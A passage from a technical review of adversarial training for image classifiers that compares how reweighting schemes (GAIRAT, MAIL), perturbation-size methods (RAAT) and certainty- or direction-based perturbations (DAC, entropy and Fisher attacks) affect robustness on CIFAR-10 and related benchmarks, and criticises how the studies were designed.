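Measuring the exact boundary distance of every training image would be expensive, so GAIRAT uses the attack that training has to run anyway. It counts the PGD steps, out of a maximum K, at which the network still gives the right answer. This count, κ, is low for images close to the boundary and zero for images that the network gets wrong before any attack. The loss on each perturbed image then gets the weight:

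w = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the setting λ shifts the balance between near and far images. A very large λ gives every image the same weight, as in plain adversarial training. GAIRAT divides the weights by their sum within each training batch.

For example, with λ = 0 and K = 10, a batch of four images with counts of 0, 3, 7 and 10 gets weights of about 1, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00005. The first two images account for 99% of the total weight, so GAIRAT nearly discards images far from the boundary. It also gives the most weight to images the network already misclassifies, however far they are past the boundary, so it doesn't single out boundary examples as this report defines them.

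GAIRAT weights all training examples equally at first so that the network can form a sensible boundary. This period lasted 60 of the 120 epochs in the main experiment. With a wide network on CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, GAIRAT raised the best robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.0% to 57.8%. At the end of training, its robust accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 46.7% for plain adversarial training. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by about one percentage point.

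### The gains disappeared under other attacks

In an appendix, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that robustness dropped to around 40% for both GAIRAT and plain adversarial training under the C&W attack, which works directly on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between this attack and the PGD examples used in training.

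They also report that a version of GAIRAT trained with 500,000 extra images scored 59.64% under AutoAttack, while the same training recipe without GAIRAT scored 59.53%. When this version reduced the weight on an image's PGD example, it added the same amount of weight to a C&W example of that image. Every image therefore stayed in robust training, so the result is little evidence about whether ignoring distant images is safe.

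In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) broke GAIRAT by multiplying the network's logits by 10 while computing the PGD attack. This changes the gradient that PGD follows but not the network's answer, because the highest logit stays the highest.

For example, suppose the correct class has a logit of 1, its closest rival 0.9 and the other eight classes 0. The gradient pushes up each wrong class in proportion to its probability. The rival's probability is 19%, but the other eight classes together have 61%, so most of the push goes to classes unlikely to overtake the correct one. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives the rival nearly all of the probability outside the correct class, so the attack concentrates on it.

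With this change, GAIRAT's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 53.8% to 43.9%. For plain adversarial training, the same change made the attack weaker, and accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.6%. The lowest accuracy under any of these attacks was 46.1% for plain training and 43.3% for GAIRAT, which put GAIRAT almost three points behind instead of ahead.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which a defence hides the useful gradient from an attack without making the network more robust. Running ordinary PGD for 200 steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so running the same attack for longer wouldn't have exposed the problem.

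### MAIL replaces the count with a probability margin

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, agree that boundary examples deserve more weight but blame GAIRAT's failure on the step count. In their example, an image withstood 50 PGD steps and would be counted as very safe. But PGD had become stuck, so the loss stopped rising at about the 14th step, and a version with momentum and better-chosen step sizes fooled the network at the 15th. The count is also coarse, since ten steps allow only 11 possible values, and the images at the maximum include both safe and vulnerable ones.

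Their method, MAIL, uses the network's probabilities instead:

PM = (probability of the correct class) − (highest probability of any other class)

The margin PM is 1 for a confident right answer, 0 on the boundary and −1 for a confident wrong answer. MAIL normally computes it on the perturbed image and sets the weight to:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(γ(PM − b)))

Here b is the margin at which the weight is one half, and γ controls how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows. Wang, Liu and colleagues used γ = 10 and b = −0.5 when they added MAIL to plain adversarial training. These settings give a weight of 0.007 to an image that the attack moves exactly onto the boundary and 0.99 to one that it turns into a confident error, so this version trains mostly on images that the attack pushes well past the boundary. With TRADES, they used γ = 2 and b = 0, which keeps every weight between 0.12 and 0.88.

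The probability margin avoids the problems of counting steps, but it isn't a distance. In the linear example at the start of this report, dividing f by 10 doesn't move the boundary, so the point (1, 1) is still 0.4 away from it, but the point's probability margin falls from 0.76 to 0.10.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a ResNet-18 and averaging five runs:

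| Training method | Unperturbed | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| MAIL with plain adversarial training | 84.52% | 55.25% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.89% | 50.60% |

Under PGD, GAIRAT was almost six points better than plain adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it was more than 11 points worse. MAIL recovered most of the lost accuracy but did not improve on plain training. It improved TRADES by 2.5 points on this network but by only 0.5 on a wider one, where the standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.4. With MART, another variant of adversarial training, MAIL lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.4% to 47.2%. MAIL therefore helped clearly in only one of these cases,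 TRADES on the narrower network, where the weights were mild and the loss on unperturbed images weighted every image equally.

GAIRAT and MAIL also do poorly in later figures. Wang, Ye and colleagues list CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack as 37.7% for GAIRAT and 39.6% for MAIL with a PreAct ResNet-18. Some of their figures come from earlier papers. Yu and colleagues got 48.0% from plain adversarial training with the same architecture, although other settings may have differed.

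The loss of robustness could come entirely from neglecting images far from the boundary, since both methods raise the weight of near images by lowering the weight of far ones. These failures therefore don't show that boundary examples are useless. Hitaj and colleagues lean towards this explanation, writing that the weighting biases the model to ignore some training samples. Separating the effects of near and far images requires changing one group while leaving the other alone.

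### Changing one group's perturbations at a time

Wang, Ye and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, changing the size of the perturbations instead of the weights. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with PGD at 8/255, leaving images that the network got wrong unperturbed. They defined a boundary example as a correctly classified image that an attack can still fool with a tenth of the usual budget, or 0.8/255. They then trained four more networks:

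- two in which boundary examples had perturbations of at most 0.8/255, or none at all
- two in which all other correctly classified images had perturbations of at most 0.8/255, or none at all

Wang, Ye and colleagues found that reducing the perturbations of training examples near the decision boundary had almost no influence on robustness, and that a suitable small perturbation improved accuracy on unperturbed images. Reducing the perturbations of the other images badly damaged robustness. The results are shown as training curves without stated values, so the exact size of the small effect near the boundary is unclear.

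The paper concludes that changing the weights or perturbation sizes of boundary examples matters little for learning robustness, but its experiment didn't vary any weights. Even when the boundary examples weren't perturbed, they stayed in the training set with their correct labels and could still influence where the boundary went. The experiment therefore tests whether these images need strong perturbations, and can't show whether training needs the images themselves.

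### How large is the boundary group?

A simpler explanation is that the group is tiny. Wang, Ye and colleagues don't report its share of the data, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Their ResNet-18 trained with plain PGD classified 82.9% of test images correctly when unperturbed and 46.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255. So about 36% of test images were classified correctly but were less than 8/255 from the boundary. If their distances were spread evenly over that range, a tenth of them, or about 3.6% of all test images, would be within 0.8/255 of the boundary.

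The other correctly classified images would then make up about 79% of the total, some 22 times as many. Removing the perturbations from that group makes adversarial training nearly the same as ordinary training, which would damage robustness regardless of what the images were like.

Boundary examples might also have had little effect because there are so few of them, even if each is as useful as any other image. They make up about 4% of the correctly classified images. If every correctly classified image contributed equally to the 46.7% robust accuracy, removing the perturbations from boundary examples would lower it by about two percentage points. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because the network can learn much of the same thing from the remaining images. A drop of one or two points is easy to overlook in a training curve.

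This estimate comes from test images and a separate training run, so the true share during training could be quite different. A better control would remove the perturbations from an equal number of randomly chosen images that are not boundary examples. If this reduced robustness more than removing them from the boundary examples did, it would support the claim that perturbing boundary examples is unusually unhelpful.

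### Could these images become robust at all?

When training selects a boundary example, the example already fails under an attack of 0.8/255, so it also fails at 8/255. To withstand the larger attack, its distance from the decision boundary would have to grow at least tenfold. If training can't achieve this for most of these images, perturbing them by the full 8/255 can't make them robust and could only help by teaching the network something about other images.

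There is some evidence that a classifier could keep every image further than the perturbation budget from its decision boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that images from different classes in common datasets are usually more than twice the budget apart, which leaves room for such a boundary between them. However, adversarial training may be unable to find such a classifier or to make it work on new images.

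Images can also join or leave the group during training. The training method that Wang, Ye and colleagues built on this experiment uses the current network to select, at each step, which images to treat as close. An image whose distance grows past 0.8/255 gets the full perturbation again. If the experiment worked the same way, the smaller perturbations may only have delayed the full ones for many images. Checking this would require tracking how long each image stays in the group and whether it is robust by the end.

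### Other thresholds and other datasets

Wang, Ye and colleagues also varied the threshold and found that a suitable choice improved both robustness and accuracy on unperturbed images. They compared the groups only on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, so it isn't known whether the result holds for other data.

Other studies divide the training examples differently and reach different conclusions. The method in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) runs a simple attack on every training image to find the easily attacked ones, then uses adversarial training only on these and ordinary training on the rest. This gave comparable robustness and was 2 to 3.5 times faster.

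This can be reconciled with the finding that images further from the boundary need full perturbations if the perturbations that matter most are those of images at intermediate distances, which the attack can reach but which are not right next to the boundary. An attack with a budget near 8/255 would select far more images than one with a budget of 0.8/255. By the same rough estimate as before, about 32% of test images lie between those two distances, and Wang, Ye and colleagues would count all of them as non-boundary images. Splitting the images into several distance bands of equal size would test this explanation directly.

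Two further methods use closeness to the decision boundary to make training more efficient. *BulletTrain* (2021) finds boundary examples during training and concentrates on them, and reports a better trade-off between accuracy and computation. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) selects extra unlabelled images that are about equally far from several cluster centres in the network's internal representation, which suggests that they are near the boundary. Training with these images gave comparable robustness much more efficiently. Both results suggest that images far from the boundary are often redundant, which is a weaker claim than that near images should dominate the loss.

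Other evidence suggests that difficult images can hurt robustness, but most of it concerns a different group from the images near the decision boundary. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment with 10,000 hard and 10,000 random CIFAR-10 images. After the learning rate had dropped, robust test accuracy fell when training continued with the hard images included and rose when it continued with only the random ones. On SVHN, Liu and colleagues found that training on only the 20,000 hardest images gave trivial performance.

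Neither study chose its images by their distance from the decision boundary. In the first, an image counts as hard if the network often got it wrong during training. An image that the network consistently gets wrong can be far from the boundary on the wrong side, whereas a boundary example is on the right side. Training on a mislabelled picture of a cat may be harmful, but that is little evidence that training on a correctly labelled cat the network only just recognises is harmful too. GAIRAT and MAIL give high weights to both kinds of image, which may be part of their problem.

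### Perturbations as patterns to learn

To explain their result, Wang, Ye and colleagues instead suggest that fully perturbed boundary examples lack patterns that the network can learn and apply to new images. Training on them then complicates the boundary, which lowers accuracy on unperturbed images without improving robustness. They argue that smaller perturbations could become patterns the network learns, rather than noise.

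This leads to what they call Robust Alignment. They want the network's internal representation to follow the perturbation even while the label stays the same. If h(x) is the output of any layer for an image x, and δ is the full perturbation, the aim is:

h(x + μδ) − h(x) = μ[h(x + δ) − h(x)], for every μ between 0 and 1

Half of the perturbation should therefore move the representation half as far as the whole perturbation does.

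The experiment doesn't measure whether patterns are learnable, so it supports this account only indirectly. Perturbation learning could test the account more directly by training one new classifier on perturbed boundary examples and another on an equal number of other perturbed images. If full perturbations of boundary examples lack learnable patterns, the first classifier should do worse on ordinary test images.

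### RAAT and its results

Their training method, RAAT, combines reduced perturbations with an extra penalty. For the penalty, it makes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of an image, a and b, and attacks each to get a′ and b′. It blends the attacked images in a random proportion m and compares two predictions:

f(m a′ + (1 − m) b′) and m f(a) + (1 − m) f(b)

Here f gives the network's class probabilities. The penalty grows as the prediction for the blended attacked images differs more from the blend of the predictions for the unattacked ones. RAAT applies the penalty only to images that the network classifies correctly.

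The penalty matches the stated aim only loosely. If a and b are identical and the two attacks find the same perturbation, it just penalizes any change in the final prediction under attack, so earlier layers could still respond to the perturbation. Wang, Ye and colleagues also prove that the penalty limits the network's derivatives of every order, but the proof assumes a perturbation budget shrinking to zero, and they train with a budget of 8/255.

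They tested RAAT on three datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The closest competitor was Cons-AT, which trains a network to give similar predictions for attacked versions of two random crops or flips. Each cell below gives accuracy on unperturbed images and then under AutoAttack at 8/255, for a ResNet-18 averaged over three runs:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
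|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.92%, 46.74% | 56.56%, 25.02% | 46.32%, 17.07% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42%, 47.72% | 58.53%, 25.39% | 46.54%, 17.60% |
| RAAT | 83.69%, 47.94% | 58.53%, 25.65% | 46.77%, 17.88% |

RAAT improved on plain adversarial training in every column, and unlike GAIRAT, it kept an advantage under AutoAttack, though a smaller one. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was 2.7 points under ten-step PGD and 1.2 points under AutoAttack. RAAT's lead over Cons-AT under AutoAttack was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, about the same as the variation between runs. When Wang, Ye and colleagues added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger existing method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.7% to 51.7% under AutoAttack and from 82.1% to 82.8% on unperturbed images.

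On CIFAR-10, they report that the reduced perturbations and the penalty each improved both kinds of accuracy. But this doesn't isolate the effect of boundary examples. In RAAT's loss as they write it, an image gets the smaller perturbation whenever the network misclassifies it after the weak attack, which includes images that the network misclassified before the attack. The plain network in the table misclassified 17% of test images before any attack, while only an estimated 3.6% were boundary examples. Most of the images with reduced perturbations may therefore not be boundary examples, and the benefit could come from using smaller perturbations on images that the network already gets wrong.

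## What predicts a useful training perturbation better than its size?

The direction of a perturbation can matter more than its length. In one linear model, replacing one training perturbation with another of the same length raises robust error from 0.4% to 18.5%. Networks also become more robust when they train on adversarial examples for which their predictions are less certain, although the experiments that lower certainty also change other things. Model uncertainty, Fisher geometry and expansiveness have weaker support as predictors, because the studies either let the perturbation's length vary or rely mainly on theory and correlation. In this section, size means the training budget ε unless stated otherwise.

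### Holding size fixed

To be a better predictor than size, a property must still predict robust generalisation among perturbations of the same size. The best evidence comes from training two networks with the same training budget, changing only the property between them, and attacking both at the same test budget.

Correlation is weaker evidence of what causes robust overfitting. The budget stays at 8/255 throughout a normal run of adversarial training, so a change in budget can't be the cause. But the losses, the weights and the model's certainty all change as overfitting sets in, and any of them could accompany it without causing it. Loss, difficulty and closeness to the boundary have already given mixed results.

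Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal lengths, because some attacks stop before they reach the edge of the budget.

### Perturbations aimed at the class signal

Clarysse and colleagues studied directed attacks, which remove information about the true class, on a linear classifier with more input features than training examples. The first feature is the signal, which is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The other d − 1 features are random noise with standard deviation σ. A directed attack changes only the signal, by at most ε < r/2, so the true class never changes.

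With so few examples, the noise alone can separate the training classes perfectly. Let γ be the widest margin at which it does so, which is roughly σ√((d − 1)/n) for n examples. After long training, the classifier weights the signal and the noise in the ratio r − 2ε_train to 2γ. A larger training budget therefore makes the classifier rely less on the signal and more on the noise. Its robust error is:

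Φ[(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / (σγ)]

Φ(t) is again the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. For example, take the settings of one of their simulations, with 1,000 input numbers, 50 examples, r = 12, σ = 1 and a test budget of 4. Then γ is about 4.5, and the formula gives:

| Training budget | Robust error at a test budget of 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 32.7% |

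The test budget is the same in every row, so a harder test can't explain the rise, although it could in the earlier sweeps over training budgets.

We can also hold a perturbation's length fixed and change only its direction. Clarysse and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Li, Fang and colleagues that adversarial training of a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the widest margin under attack. An unrestricted ℓ2 attack narrows every boundary's margin by the same amount, so training against it gives the same boundary as ordinary training, as long as the classes remain separable under attack. Here the training examples are about 7.5 from the best boundary, so the classes remain separable at an ℓ2 budget of 4. The resulting classifier has a robust error of 0.4% against the directed attack, compared with 18.5% after training with directed perturbations of the same ℓ2 length.

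Clarysse and colleagues prove that small ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, have the same harmful effect as attacks deliberately restricted to the signal. The worst ℓ1 perturbation puts the whole change on the input with the largest weight, which in their setting is the signal.

The result requires scarce data, since the proof assumes fewer examples than noise inputs. But when data are extremely scarce, the gap between the two kinds of training shrinks again because ordinary training also fails to find the signal.

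### Darker birds and black squares

Clarysse and colleagues tested the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, where the task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. One attack brightened or darkened the whole bird by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, and another added motion blur to the bird. Both left the background unchanged. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so ordinary training had a standard error below 10% even with the smallest training sets.

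With 20 training images, robust error rose steadily as the training budget increased from zero. The attack changed the network's answer on slightly fewer images, but the network made many more mistakes on unperturbed ones. Early stopping narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary training, but robust error for the lighting attack was still 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. With more data, adversarial training lowered robust error instead, and for the blur attack it already did so with 50 images.

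By contrast, adversarial training with small ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets improved robustness to the same attacks even with very few images. Clarysse and colleagues conclude that the harm is specific to directed attacks. But the lighting attack could change each colour value of the bird by 0.3, about 38 times the ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The image comparison therefore varies both direction and size, and only the linear model separates them.

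Their CIFAR-10 experiment comes closer to a fixed-size test. The attack blacked out a 2 × 2 square of the image. In training, they used gradients to pick the K most promising positions for the square, tried each one, and kept the one with the highest loss. Raising K produced squares that raised the loss more but were no larger. With 500 training images, using these squares increased robust error, because the extra mistakes on unperturbed images outweighed the reduced sensitivity to the attack.

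Clarysse and colleagues hypothesise that, when data are scarce, one should avoid training with attacks that remove a lot of class information, regardless of which attack the model will face later. They did not test this.

### The least smooth direction

Direction also affects how much damage an attack of a given size can do at test time. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, derive the best error rate that any learning method can guarantee over a broad class of data distributions. They measure the size of the test attack by its radius r in the ℓ2 norm.

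The analysis starts with the probability that each input belongs to the positive class. The best possible boundary is where this probability equals one half. The probability may change more abruptly in some input directions than in others, so each direction has a smoothness exponent β, with lower values allowing more abrupt changes. Another exponent, α, limits how many inputs have a probability close to one half.

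The guaranteed error has two parts. The part that shrinks with more data depends on an average of the smoothness exponents. The part due to the attack depends on the lowest exponent, β_min. When αβ_min is less than 1, that part is proportional to:

r^[β_min(1 + α)/(β_min + 1)]

For example, if α is 0.5 and r is 0.01, the harm from the attack, ignoring constants, is about 0.03 when β_min is 1 and about three times as large, 0.1, when β_min is 0.5. Making the other directions smoother doesn't change how this harm grows with r.

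The reason is that a classifier adds error whether it follows or ignores a switch in the more likely class within a narrow region. Ignoring the switch in a region of width h adds an error of order h^(β_min + 1). Following it adds an error of order r, because an attack can push nearby inputs across it. With r = 0.01 and β_min = 1, the two errors are equal at a width of about 0.1, so ignoring the switch adds less error in narrower regions. In the worst case, this added error remains even if the distribution is known perfectly.

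Zhang, Peng and Yang also simulated data with one rough direction and one smooth one. A classifier that could smooth by different amounts in the two directions had noticeably lower adversarial risk at small radii than one that had to smooth equally in both. The two classifiers had similar risk at large radii.

These results show that radius alone doesn't determine how much damage an attack does. They don't compare training perturbations, and they don't imply that training perturbations should point in the least smooth direction. In the linear model of Clarysse and colleagues, aiming training perturbations at the direction that mattered most caused the harm.

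### Adversarial certainty

Adversarial certainty describes how a model responds to a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues measure it as the average variance of the model's logits on attacked images. For example, logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have a variance of 3, while logits of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.5. The model favours the first class in both cases, but is much less certain in the second.

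They arrived at this measure by comparing two checkpoints of one adversarially trained network. The final network was confidently right about adversarial versions of its training images. The earlier checkpoint with the best robust test accuracy was less certain. This is only a correlation, so they built a training method, Decrease Adversarial Certainty (DAC), to test the idea by intervention. Each training iteration has two steps:

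1. Attack the current network, measure its certainty on the perturbed images, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.
2. Attack the adjusted network with the same budget, then update its weights as in ordinary adversarial training.

The first step makes the adversarial examples used in the second step less certain without changing the perturbation budget. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, first without DAC and then with it. The small network is a PreAct ResNet-18 and the wide one is a WideResNet-34.

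| Dataset and network | Base method | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | Plain | 45.7%, 48.2% | 39.7%, 42.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small | TRADES | 48.1%, 49.0% | 45.0%, 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small | MART | 46.0%, 47.7% | 44.7%, 47.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Plain | 51.9%, 53.3% | 45.8%, 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | TRADES | 52.6%, 54.0% | 47.7%, 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | MART | 50.3%, 51.5% | 44.9%, 47.7% |
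| SVHN, small | Plain | 46.0%, 48.2% | 39.5%, 40.7% |
| SVHN, small | TRADES | 48.7%, 50.5% | 45.0%, 46.2% |
| SVHN, small | MART | 47.4%, 48.5% | 44.5%, 46.2% |
| SVHN, wide | Plain | 49.5%, 50.4% | 41.7%, 42.3% |

DAC helped in every row, by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points at the best checkpoint. It also raised the best accuracy under 20-step PGD for plain adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, from 66.0% to 69.1% on CIFAR-10, from 66.5% to 69.1% on SVHN, and from 39.2% to 40.8% on CIFAR-100.

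Some of the gains under weaker attacks are misleading. For the wide SVHN network, DAC raised the best accuracy by 14.5 points under 20-step PGD and 14.7 points under the C&W attack, but by only 0.9 points under AutoAttack. GAIRAT showed a similar pattern, although DAC kept a small advantage under AutoAttack.

### Does certainty cause the improvement?

The budget was the same with and without DAC, so it can't explain the gains. But DAC adds a weight update to every iteration, which could help for reasons unrelated to certainty. To test this, a control could move the weights just as far in a direction that leaves certainty unchanged.

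Zhang and colleagues compared different measures of certainty within DAC. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the best accuracy under 20-step PGD was 49.2% without DAC and 52.2% with DAC using logit variance. Replacing logit variance with the entropy of the predictions gave 51.0%, and replacing it with the model's confidence gave 51.1%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on measuring certainty by variance. This is reassuring because logit variance depends on scale, so halving every logit cuts it to a quarter without changing any predictions.

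They also trained the final, overfitted network for one more epoch with different sizes of the step that lowers certainty. Certainty kept falling as the step grew, but robust accuracy rose only until the step size reached about 1.3 and then fell. When they started from the best checkpoint instead, the gains were smaller and accuracy didn't fall even at a step size of 2. Lower certainty therefore predicts better robustness only within a range that depends on the network.

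Two other training methods also lowered certainty, although neither was designed to. Adversarial weight perturbation trains the network to withstand harmful changes to its weights, and consistency regularisation encourages it to respond similarly to differently altered versions of an attacked image. Adding DAC to plain adversarial training raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points, but adding it to adversarial weight perturbation raised it by only 0.6 points. Lowering certainty may be part of how DAC and the other two methods work, or certainty may fall whenever a method reduces overfitting.

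### A theorem that ties certainty to size

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem to support their hypothesis. Each example in their artificial data has one strong feature, which usually matches the label, and d weak features, which average η times the label. The attack does not change the strong feature, but it changes the average of the weak ones to (η − ε) times the label. The classifier divides the sum of the weak features by a positive number w and adds the strong feature.

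They prove that when ε is between η − w/d and η, a larger ε lowers certainty and, after one training step on the perturbed examples, increases robustness to a stronger test attack.

For example, if η = 0.1, d = 100 and w = 5, the theorem covers training budgets from 0.05 to 0.1. At a budget of 0.05, the weak features add 100 × 0.05/5 = 1 to the average score, as much as the strong feature does when it matches the label. At 0.1, they add nothing on average. The larger perturbation therefore makes the prediction less certain and is better to train on.

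But size and certainty always change together here, so the theorem supports the intuition that larger budgets are better just as well as it supports the certainty hypothesis. The test budget is between 0.1 and 0.2 in this example, so raising the training budget also brings it closer to the test budget. Only the DAC experiments vary certainty at a fixed budget.

### Following uncertainty instead of loss

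Another way to get examples the model is less certain about is to change what the attack maximises. *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations* (Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues, 2022) replaces the loss with the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, which is highest when the model assigns every class the same probability. The attack otherwise works like PGD. It doesn't need the image's label, because entropy depends only on the prediction.

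Suppose there are two classes and the correct one starts with a probability of 90%:

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.33 |

An attack that maximises loss keeps pushing examples after they cross the decision boundary. Entropy peaks at the boundary, where the model gives each of the two classes a 50% probability, so an attack that maximises entropy can use a large budget without pushing examples deep into the other class.

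Pagliardini and colleagues illustrate the benefit of uncertainty-driven training with an artificial dataset in which the gap between two classes widens from one end to the other. A small perturbation budget left the boundary poorly placed at the wide end. With a larger budget, loss-driven training misclassified examples at the narrow end. Uncertainty-driven training got close to the best boundary with a budget twice as large. They also report a competitive trade-off between accuracy and robustness to ordinary loss-based attacks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

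Changing the attack's objective is an intervention, but the artificial example doesn't hold perturbation size fixed. The budget doubled, and the perturbations' length varied with each input's distance to the decision boundary. Even with equal budgets, entropy-driven perturbations would often be shorter than loss-driven ones, so their length could explain a better result.

With more than two classes, entropy may also peak away from the boundary. For ten classes, entropy is 0.69 when two classes are tied at 50%, but 2.30 when all ten are tied. The attack might therefore cross the boundary, or move along it, toward an input for which the model gives every class a similar probability.

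### Changing the whole prediction

Perturbations can also be chosen using measures other than loss and entropy. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* that some perturbations raise the loss without changing the predicted class or greatly changing the order of the other classes. Their first method maximises the loss plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the perturbation moves the predicted probabilities from those for the original image.

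The second method looks for the direction in which a small step changes the model's output probabilities most, as measured by KL divergence. For a short perturbation δ, this divergence is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, so the best direction for a fixed ℓ2 length is F's principal eigenvector. With only two classes, this eigenvector lies along the same line as the gradient of the loss, so the method offers a new direction only when there are more than two.

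They used a nominal training budget of 8/255 throughout and tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

| Attack used in training | Unperturbed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss only (plain PGD) | 78.9% | 62.4% |
| KL divergence only (TRADES) | 80.7% | 64.9% |
| Loss plus KL divergence | 81.9% | 70.2% |
| Principal Fisher direction | 82.7% | 70.5% |

This comparison may not hold perturbation size fixed. The published algorithm for the combined attack takes repeated steps without bringing the perturbation back within the budget, so its perturbations could exceed 8/255. Another problem is that TRADES differs from the other methods in its training objective as well as its attack.

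The Fisher attack takes a single step of exactly 8/255 on each colour value, which fixes its ℓ∞ size. But an eigenvector determines only a line, and the algorithm has no rule for choosing which way to move along it. F predicts the same change in the probabilities for δ and −δ, even though one might raise the loss and the other lower it.

The test attack was also much weaker than the training budget allowed. A full 8/255 perturbation has an ℓ2 norm more than three times the test budget, so the results don't show which method gives the most robustness at 8/255.

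Wei and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalue of F after training. A lower value means that small input changes affect the predictions less, but it predicted robustness poorly. The median was 0.14 for plain PGD and 0.30 for TRADES, although TRADES was more robust. The median was 0.11 for the combined attack and 0.03 for the Fisher attack, although their robust accuracies were nearly equal.

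### How the sign step amplifies small differences

The attack's update rule may matter as well as its objective. In an ℓ∞ attack, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each input value, so the gradient's size doesn't affect the step. With a step size of 2/255, a gradient of 0.001 moves the value up by 2/255, and a gradient of −0.001 moves it down by 2/255. A tiny difference between two inputs, or between two versions of a network, can therefore become a difference of 4/255 after one step. An attack that amplifies small differences in this way is called expansive.

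Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, attributes robust overfitting in PGD-based adversarial training to the sign function, which gives the attack poor expansiveness. Like Hosseini and colleagues, Tian argues from stability. If the attack amplifies small differences, changing one training example can have a larger effect on the final network, which weakens the guarantee on unseen data. Tian's results are also only upper bounds on the gap between training and test performance. Expansiveness affects both how large the bound is to begin with and how fast it shrinks with more data.

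Tian also found that the perturbed data become progressively harder to learn from during adversarial training. Tian perturbed data using a network at different stages of its adversarial training, then trained new networks on the results. The new networks' generalisation gap followed the original network's robust generalisation gap. Tian links the trend to increasing local dispersion, which is how widely the attack scatters nearby inputs. This evidence is a correlation over the course of training.

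To vary expansiveness, Tian replaced the sign function with tanh, a smoother function with adjustable steepness. With a steepness of 100, gradients of 0.001 and −0.001 give about a tenth of a full step in each direction, so the two steps are much closer together than with the sign function. But tanh also shortens the steps wherever the gradient is small, so the final perturbation may be shorter even if the budget is the same. Separating the effect of expansiveness from that of size would require rescaling the tanh perturbations to the same length as the sign perturbations.

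## How should a training objective set the perturbation size?

In this section, size means the budget or length of the perturbation that an image gets in training. A training objective can give every image the same budget, or let the budget depend on the image (for example, its distance to the decision boundary), its class or the stage of training. Smaller budgets for images near the boundary usually raise clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images), but under strong attacks at 8/255 they change robustness only slightly or lower it. There is better evidence that larger budgets for rare classes improve both clean accuracy and robustness, although the common classes lose some robustness.

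### Three images and one budget

Suppose a classifier labels three images correctly, and their ℓ∞ distances to the decision boundary are 2, 5 and 12, in units of 1/255. Standard adversarial training attacks each image with a budget of 8. The attack can move the first image 6 units further than necessary to change the classifier's answer, and the second image 3 units further. It can't change the answer for the third. Training then uses the original label as the target for all three perturbed images.

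Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that a perturbation size of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, which lowers clean accuracy, and needlessly small for others, which lowers robustness. They show a training picture of a bird that a change of less than 8/255 can turn into a picture of a deer. A network that labels everything within 8/255 of the original picture "bird" therefore mislabels the deer.

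Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that images of different classes in common datasets are usually more than twice the budget apart, which is in tension with this argument. The deer near the bird are not in the training set. If they aren't in the test set either, misclassifying them can't directly lower the measured accuracy, so any loss must come from changes to the decision boundary elsewhere.

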